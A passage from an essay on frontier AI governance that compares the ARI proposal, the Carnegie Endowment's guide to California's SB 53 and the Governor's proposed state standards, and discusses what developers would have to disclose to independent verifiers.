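ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* proposes different requirements: developers alone shouldn't set the safety standards, independent assessors should confirm that companies meet them, and evaluation results should be public. The working group's history of seat belts gives some support to mandates. It cites an estimate that seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades, and the federal government had required carmakers to install them, not just describe their approach to crashes. But regulators already knew that seat belts worked, whereas disclosure about AI is partly a way to find out which safeguards work.

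In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and say that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They count the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. If the law is meant to produce evidence, "appropriate safeguards" is a poor description of a developer's methods, because a legislator can't learn from it what worked.

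The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November under which the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards. Independent organisations would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order an emergency shutdown. The Legislature would have to pass most of these proposals into law.

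If it did, developers would have to explain their methods to the verifiers even if they didn't publish them. A verifier checking the example filter would want to see the virologists' 300 original requests, which no sensible rule would require developers to publish.
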